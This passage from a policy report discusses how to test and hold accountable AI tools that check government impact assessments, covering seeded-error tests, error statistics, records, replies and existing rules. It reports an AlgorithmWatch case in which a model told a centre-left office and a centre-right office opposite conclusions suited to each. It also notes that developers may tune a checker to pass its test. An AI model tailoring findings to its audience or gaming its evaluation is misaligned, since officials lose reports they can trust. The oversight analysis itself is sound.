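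The number of people who object to a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Officials could instead group objections by claim, answer each group once, and require every objection to quote the passage and the evidence against it. They could deal first with objections that would change the conclusion. But a department that sorts objections to its own work can dismiss the good ones with the bad, so it would be better for the non-partisan agency to sort them.

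Constant criticism might also make people distrust analysis that is mostly sound. A government that wanted to discredit its own statisticians could publish a long list of minor errors as easily as the opposition could. A checker can limit the damage by reporting how many claims it confirmed and whether any error affects the conclusion, though newspapers may still report only the number of errors.

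Forethought hopes for the opposite effect in the long run. If officials expect others to notice misleading claims, they have a reason to make fewer of them, which would give the public better grounds for trust. Nobody has tested this with official analysis. It also depends on people being able to tell a reliable checker from one biased in the government's favor, because a government with a bad rating could set up its own checker to get a good rating.

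## What tests, records and rules would keep an AI checker accountable?

Testers need to run an AI checker on documents whose errors they already know to find out whether it is reliable or merely flattering. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows how little a badly designed test can achieve. The report examined how the province approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which turn recorded conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes.

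The province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings and let them produce the notes offline. Bidders signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and sent in the best result. Medical evaluators still found mistakes in the notes of all 20 approved systems, and 12 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

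The mistakes hardly affected the outcome, because accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points and a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Accuracy had no minimum score. A bidder with zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have scored 437, above the pass mark of 371.

### Designing a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test for an AI checker should use real documents of the kind it will review, such as 50 impact assessments of varying length from several departments. Unpublished drafts are best, because the model can't have seen them in training. Before errors are planted, two experts read each document and list the errors it already contains, so that the tester doesn't count a correct objection to an original flaw as a false alarm.

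The tester then plants errors of each kind and decides in advance what will count as finding them.

| Kind of error | How to plant it | What counts as finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Count one benefit twice and carry the new total through the document | Naming both entries |
| Sourcing | Replace a citation with a real study that does not support the claim | Saying that the study does not support it |
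| Hidden assumption | Delete the sentence that gives the take-up rate, but keep the results that depend on it | Asking for the take-up rate |
| Omitted alternative | Remove one option and every reference to it | Naming that option or a close equivalent |
| Overconfidence | Replace a range with its midpoint | Saying that the evidence supports only a range |

A tester who plants a wrong total in a document can change it on one page or everywhere it appears. If it changes on one page only, the checker can catch the error by noticing that two pages disagree, without redoing the sum. Real documents contain both kinds of error, so the test should include both and report the results separately.

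Different people should plant the errors and write the checker's instructions. A second expert should confirm that each planted passage is wrong and that a reader with the same material could find the error. The tester should also run the checker on a clean copy of each document. If the checker raises the same objection there, it was not reacting to the planted error.

Some claims in the test should be impossible to verify from the material supplied, so that the right answer is "cannot verify". In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 language models for the City of Amsterdam and found that models that answered factual questions accurately were not necessarily good at flagging questions they couldn't answer.

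The main results are the share of each kind of error found and the number of false alarms per document. The tester should also repeat each check several times to see how much the findings vary, and compare the checker's severity ratings with the experts'. In a second round, the auditors who will use the checker should review half the documents with it and half without it, since people may overlook errors that it doesn't flag.

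A checker should have to reach a minimum score for each kind of error it will be used to find. With a single overall pass mark, a checker that is excellent at arithmetic could pass even if it can't notice missing alternatives, much as a local office in Ontario could make up for inaccurate notes.

Planted errors may still be easier or harder to find than real ones. Jordan Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* suggests a test that uses real cases. An agency would have a model summarise the public comments on a past rule, then compare the summary with the agency's own analysis. An AI checker could be tested in a similar way on old assessments whose errors have since been found. The model may have read about famous cases in training, so little-known ones make a better test.

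The results also have to make sense to the people choosing the tool. Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 people across Amsterdam's administration and found that even technical staff struggled to relate benchmark scores to their own work. Some said that, given raw scores, they would be tempted to pick the highest. An auditor would learn more from "In a typical assessment it misses 2 errors in 20 and raises 4 false alarms" than from "90%".

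### How much 50 planted errors can prove

Suppose a checker finds 45 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 90%. Another 50 errors of the same kinds would probably give a different rate. The standard error measures how much the rate varies by chance. For a detection rate *p* and *n* planted errors, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50), or about 4.2 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side of 90% runs from roughly 82% to 98%.

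That shortcut gives a range that is slightly too high when the rate is close to 100%. The Wilson interval, a better approximation, gives 79% to 96%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The checker might therefore miss anywhere from one error in 23 to more than one in five.

| Errors planted | Errors found | Likely range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
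| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

The first row matters because a test with 50 errors has only ten of each kind. A checker that finds nine of the ten omitted alternatives may have a true detection rate of only 60%, and one that finds all ten may have a rate of only about 72%.

These ranges assume that each error is an independent trial. If the tester plants ten errors in each of five documents, a confusing document may cause the checker to miss several. If results from the same document have a correlation of 0.1, the 50 errors provide about as much information as 26 independent ones (50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1)). The range then widens to between 73% and 97%. Planting one error in each of 50 documents avoids this, but the experts have to read ten times as many documents.

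An auditor has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, because an update that improves a model in general can make it worse at a particular task. Changes to the instructions or the search software also call for a new test. Suppose the old version found 45 of the 50 planted errors and the new version found 41, missing six that the old one caught and catching two that the old one missed. That decline could easily be luck, because two equally good versions that disagreed on eight errors would split them at least that unevenly 29% of the time. Detecting a moderate decline therefore takes a few hundred planted errors.

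Testing two versions of an AI checker on the same documents makes them easier to compare, but the documents may leak into a later model's training data, or the developers may tune the checker to pass the test. The tester can keep most of the test secret, replace part of it each time, and publish the retired part so outsiders can judge how hard it was.

### The record behind a finding

An AI checker that tests well can still get a particular finding wrong, so a reviewer examining a finding has to know exactly what the model received. For *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (April 2026), AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, had a model answer two emails about regulating AI, one from a centre-left politician's office and one from a centre-right politician's. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told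 the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that it favoured caution, each time with medium confidence.

The emails also expressed different worries, so the politicians' names may not have caused the reversal. AlgorithmWatch says that other prompts did not produce the same effect. But an official who received only one of these answers, without the email that prompted it, could not have seen the problem. Ascher wants anyone who reviews a model's output to see the prompts too.

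| What to keep | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and date | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
| Every instruction, including any that the software adds | Whether somebody asked a leading question |
| The version of the document checked, and dated copies of the sources | Whether the cited passage supports the finding |
| The full output of every run, with any code | Whether somebody repeated the check until the answer suited them |
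| The human decision on each finding, with a name and a reason | Who accepted or rejected it, and on what grounds |

Software can save the first four automatically. The last takes human effort and is the one reviewers are most likely to skip under pressure. Helming and Marsh's guidelines for AlgorithmWatch, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (June 2026), propose that one named person own each piece of work and write a short record for a second person to check. The record should explain what the chatbot contributed, what the owner accepted or doubted, and which other framings of the issue the owner considered.

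Helming and Marsh give the example of a fictional transport official who lists the groups affected by traffic congestion before opening a chatbot. The official's manager can later compare that list with the final one and ask what caused the changes. Helming and Marsh don't ask for all this for every question, and they exempt simple uses such as copying data into a table, as long as somebody checks the copying.

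Since these records may contain confidential drafts, the public version will often need redactions. Someone independent of the checker's operator, such as a legislative committee with the right clearance, should be able to inspect the unredacted version.

### The department's reply and a public list of mistakes

The department that wrote an assessment knows more about it than the auditor, so it should see and comment on a finding before it is published. Suppose a checker reports that a housing assessment counts £12 million of energy savings twice. An auditor checks both entries and agrees. The department replies that one entry covers tenants and the other covers homeowners, and sends the spreadsheet. The auditor can then drop the finding, or replace it with the milder criticism that the assessment didn't explain the difference.

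The department should have a deadline for its reply, perhaps ten working days, and should not be able to veto or delay publication. An auditor should discard obvious false alarms before the department sees the rest, because a department that finds most flags wrong will stop reading carefully.

Ontario's report has a sensible format for the published version. It includes the audited bodies' responses, including one organisation's partial disagreement with a recommendation. The responsible ministry also described improvements it had made since the fieldwork ended, such as blocking high-risk AI websites. The auditors printed these claims but noted that they had not verified them and would follow up in two years.

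A right of reply will expose false alarms much better than missed errors, because a department has no reason to point out a mistake the checker overlooked. The auditor therefore needs a public log of both false alarms and missed errors. If the auditor had already published the housing finding, the log entry would record what the checker claimed, why it was wrong, who found the error, which model version was used, and whether other findings relied on the same misreading. Spot checks, outside critics and later evaluations of the policy would help identify missed errors for the log.

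The log should also give the total number of findings. If an auditor published 120 findings in a year and withdrew six, at least 5% were wrong. The true share could be higher, because departments may not have challenged the rest. Comparing two checkers by the length of their logs would be unfair, because the one with more entries may have looked harder for its mistakes. A log is more useful for tracking one checker over time, for example to see whether withdrawals increase after an update.

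### What the existing rules cover

Existing rules on government AI are mostly meant to protect people when it is used in decisions about their benefits, jobs or liberty. An AI that checks policy documents affects people only indirectly, so many of the strictest rules would not apply to it.

| Rule | Force | Would it cover an AI checker? |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's AI accountability framework | Advice | Yes, if the body running the checker chooses to follow it |
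| US budget office memorandum M-25-21, on federal AI use | Binds executive agencies | Yes for the inventory, but usually not for the strictest duties |
| US budget office memorandum M-26-04, on neutrality | Binds executive agencies, and suppliers through contracts | Yes, if an agency buys a language model for it |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Mandatory for departments as government policy, not by statute | Possibly, if it significantly influences a decision that affects the public |
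| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, with its start postponed | Usually not |

The Government Accountability Office's 2021 AI accountability framework groups good practice under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and lists questions for auditors to ask and evidence for them to request under each heading. It would suit an AI checker well because its practices include documented tests and continued monitoring, but nobody has to use it.

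The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must also test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A tool that suggests which grants to cancel might qualify, but one that lists doubtful figures in a cost estimate probably wouldn't. The memorandum does not bind the Government Accountability Office or the Congressional Budget Office, because they belong to the legislative branch.

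The December 2025 memorandum carries out a presidential order on neutrality in language models. Agencies must write the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into their contracts. The order restricts what developers build into a model, but it allows partisan answers that the user asks for. An official could therefore instruct a neutral model to defend the minister's policy without breaching the neutrality rule.

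The British standard requires a public record of what a tool does, why the organisation uses it, and how people oversee it. It applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them. Departments have also recorded some internal tools. AlgorithmWatch cites entries for Redbox, a chatbot for civil servants, and for a system that retrieves Treasury documents. But an entry describes the tool in general, so it won't show the tool's output on a particular impact assessment. The standard also doesn't bind the National Audit Office or parliamentary committees.

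Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, and must stay aware of automation bias. These would be good requirements for an AI checker, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include reviewing policy analysis. It covers areas such as policing, migration, employment and access to benefits. The high-risk duties also won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

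Article 50 of the same Act may matter more. It requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a careful auditor might not have to disclose its use of AI.

These rules largely don't cover intelligence work. The US memorandum on AI use excludes national security systems, and the EU Act exempts AI that governments use only for national security. A legislature that wants an AI checker to keep records and publish its error rate will probably have to require this in the law or mandate that sets up the checker.

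### Two sets of principles

Advice can go further than the law in the meantime. In July 2026, Fourie and colleagues published the CRAFT principles for policymakers who use language models: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Control means that a public body chooses its model, data and infrastructure deliberately, and can still do the work without the model. An audit office that let its economists go because the software was cheaper would lose that ability. Rigour means verifying what the model produces. Accountability means that a specific person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness means looking for people and ideas that the model has left out, and adding them from other sources. Transparency means saying where and how the body used the model, with more detail when the model affected the substance than when it only corrected the grammar.

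The principles depend on one another. Fourie and colleagues argue that nobody can really answer for work they neither controlled nor verified, and that disclosure makes a policy more legitimate only if the other four principles were followed first. Otherwise, a label such as "AI helped to check this assessment" would give readers no reason to trust the assessment.

Their own disclosure shows how hard it is to be transparent about AI use. It says a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and assisted with the final edit. This is more detail than most reports give, but a reader still can't tell which ideas came from the model. AlgorithmWatch similarly criticises official guidance for often calling for "human oversight" without saying what the human should look for. The UK's AI Playbook, for example, tells officials to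 review AI outputs but, according to AlgorithmWatch, assumes they can identify what the AI contributed.

Ascher's article, published by Harvard in April 2026, compares a language model to a junior employee. A manager gives a junior lawyer clear instructions, reads the work, and checks it more thoroughly when a mistake would have serious consequences. Ascher thinks agencies should treat a model the same way, with extra review by senior staff if its output informs the content of a rule. He is very sceptical of plans to automate most of the work of writing regulations, because staff could not properly review the results.

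The comparison is helpful because every government department already knows how to supervise fallible people. Ascher also acknowledges its limits, since a model lacks a junior lawyer's judgement, sense of context and professional accountability. A further difference is that one model can repeat the same mistake in every assessment a government produces, whereas a careless junior spoils only a few files.

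Ascher advises asking a model the same question more than once and being more confident if the answers agree. If they differ, the reviewer learns that the model is unsure. But agreement should increase confidence only slightly, because Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a single model's repeated answers share most of their errors.

### Do public bodies follow such rules?

The evidence so far is not encouraging, though it concerns government AI in general. In September 2026, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, reported on its documentation of five AI uses. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, one had documents describing its testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents.

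Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and missing documents don't prove that nobody ran tests. IRS managers told the inspector that they had checked the data but had not prioritized writing down the procedures. Records are required because an outsider can't tell an unrecorded check from one that never happened. The IRS's own policy calls for documentation and for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. The agency accepted the inspector's recommendations and expected to finish its impact assessments for high-impact uses in November. The budget office's memorandum had given agencies until April.

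The public inventory is also incomplete. GAO found that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025 but did not have to disclose 65 of them publicly, because they were too sensitive or were still research. The other 61 match the number that FedScoop counted in the Treasury's published list. An inventory that omits about half of an agency's systems is a weak basis for public oversight, though there may be good reasons to keep a fraud-detection model secret.

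European governments have a similar gap between principle and practice. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), coordinated by Israel's state auditor, compared 12 countries using more than 92 questions. All 12 reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. The auditors concluded that ethics often remains a matter of principle without "consistent, testable assurance". Governments also evaluated their projects inconsistently and tended to measure efficiency more than quality or risk. Not every auditor got answers to every question, so the comparison is rough.

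Ontario's procurement rules for AI scribes called for evidence that many approved suppliers didn't provide. Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five submitted no assessment of threats and privacy risks. Supply Ontario relied mostly on the suppliers' own declarations.

The province also had trouble controlling what its staff used. Between April and August 2025, the one approved chatbot accounted for 6% of their use of generative AI websites, and other popular chatbots for 94%. Only 3% of staff had completed the voluntary training course on responsible use. If analysts test their assessments with whatever chatbot they prefer, the official records will cover only a small part of the checking.

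Outsiders who ask for records have had mixed results. In the UK, New Scientist obtained seven questions that the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused one request for ministers' chatbot records in *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025).

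AlgorithmWatch itself requested the chatbot prompts of three members of the German government. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official role. Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used one for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* says the group had been waiting for the Chancellery's reply since January.

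Both statements about Wildberger can be true if the ministry doesn't count using AI to structure his thoughts as official use. A record-keeping rule for AI checkers would therefore need to cover any use that informs an official decision, whichever account or device the person used. The rule would still depend on officials admitting to informal use.

### Who answers for a wrong finding?

People have to answer for a model's mistakes, because a model can't resign, pay compensation or explain itself to a committee. Several people contribute to a published finding, and each might assume that another has checked it. Helming and Marsh list this as a separate risk and recommend naming a single owner.

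If the housing finding turns out to be wrong after publication, the auditor who signed it should answer for accepting it, and the head of the audit institution for publishing it. The institution should publish the correction as prominently as the original finding. The supplier is responsible if the software didn't work as specified in the contract, for example if it left out half the spreadsheet without warning. A minister who cancelled the scheme because of the finding is still responsible for that decision, especially if the department had already sent evidence that the finding was wrong.

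The department wrote the assessment, so it should remain responsible for every mistake in it, including any the checker missed. Otherwise, departments would have a reason to seek a lenient checker and then blame it. The audit institution should answer only for how it used the checker and what it claimed about the result. For example, if the checker catches 90% of planted errors, the institution shouldn't call an assessment error-free because the checker found nothing.

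Naming one person as the owner of a finding can also produce a scapegoat. An auditor with an hour to review 54 flags can't really answer for them, whatever the procedure says. The owner therefore needs enough time, access to the full record and the authority to withhold a finding. Harsh punishment for honest mistakes would discourage staff from recording them in the log.

### Who audits the auditor?

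If an AI checker needs an auditor, that auditor may need one too, with no obvious place to stop. Each extra layer of review also finds fewer errors. Suppose a document contains 20 errors and each layer catches 70% of those that remain. The first finds 14, the second about four and the third about one. If the layers use similar models, the later ones will find even fewer because they tend to miss the same errors.

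A seeded-error test is one way to check an AI checker without needing a better one. The tester plants errors in documents and so already knows what the checker should find. Once the test documents are retired, outsiders can examine them and judge whether the test was fair.

An AI checker is also easier to hold accountable when readers can test its findings without trusting anyone. Marchal and colleagues at Google argue that trust in AI as a source of knowledge should rest partly on falsifiability, meaning that others can show when its claims are wrong. Specific findings with page numbers meet that standard much better than general criticisms.

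Audit institutions could also test one another's AI checkers. An Estonian auditor has little stake in whether a French housing assessment looks good, and the 12-country audit shows that audit institutions can agree on common questions. But the institutions may use the same suppliers, so the visiting auditors should bring their own test documents.

None of these methods settles a dispute over an assumption with no agreed right answer, such as how much weight to give people who will live decades from now. Another round of expert review would only add another opinion. A parliamentary committee can question the auditor and the department in public and then decide, and voters can replace the committee's members if they dislike its decisions.
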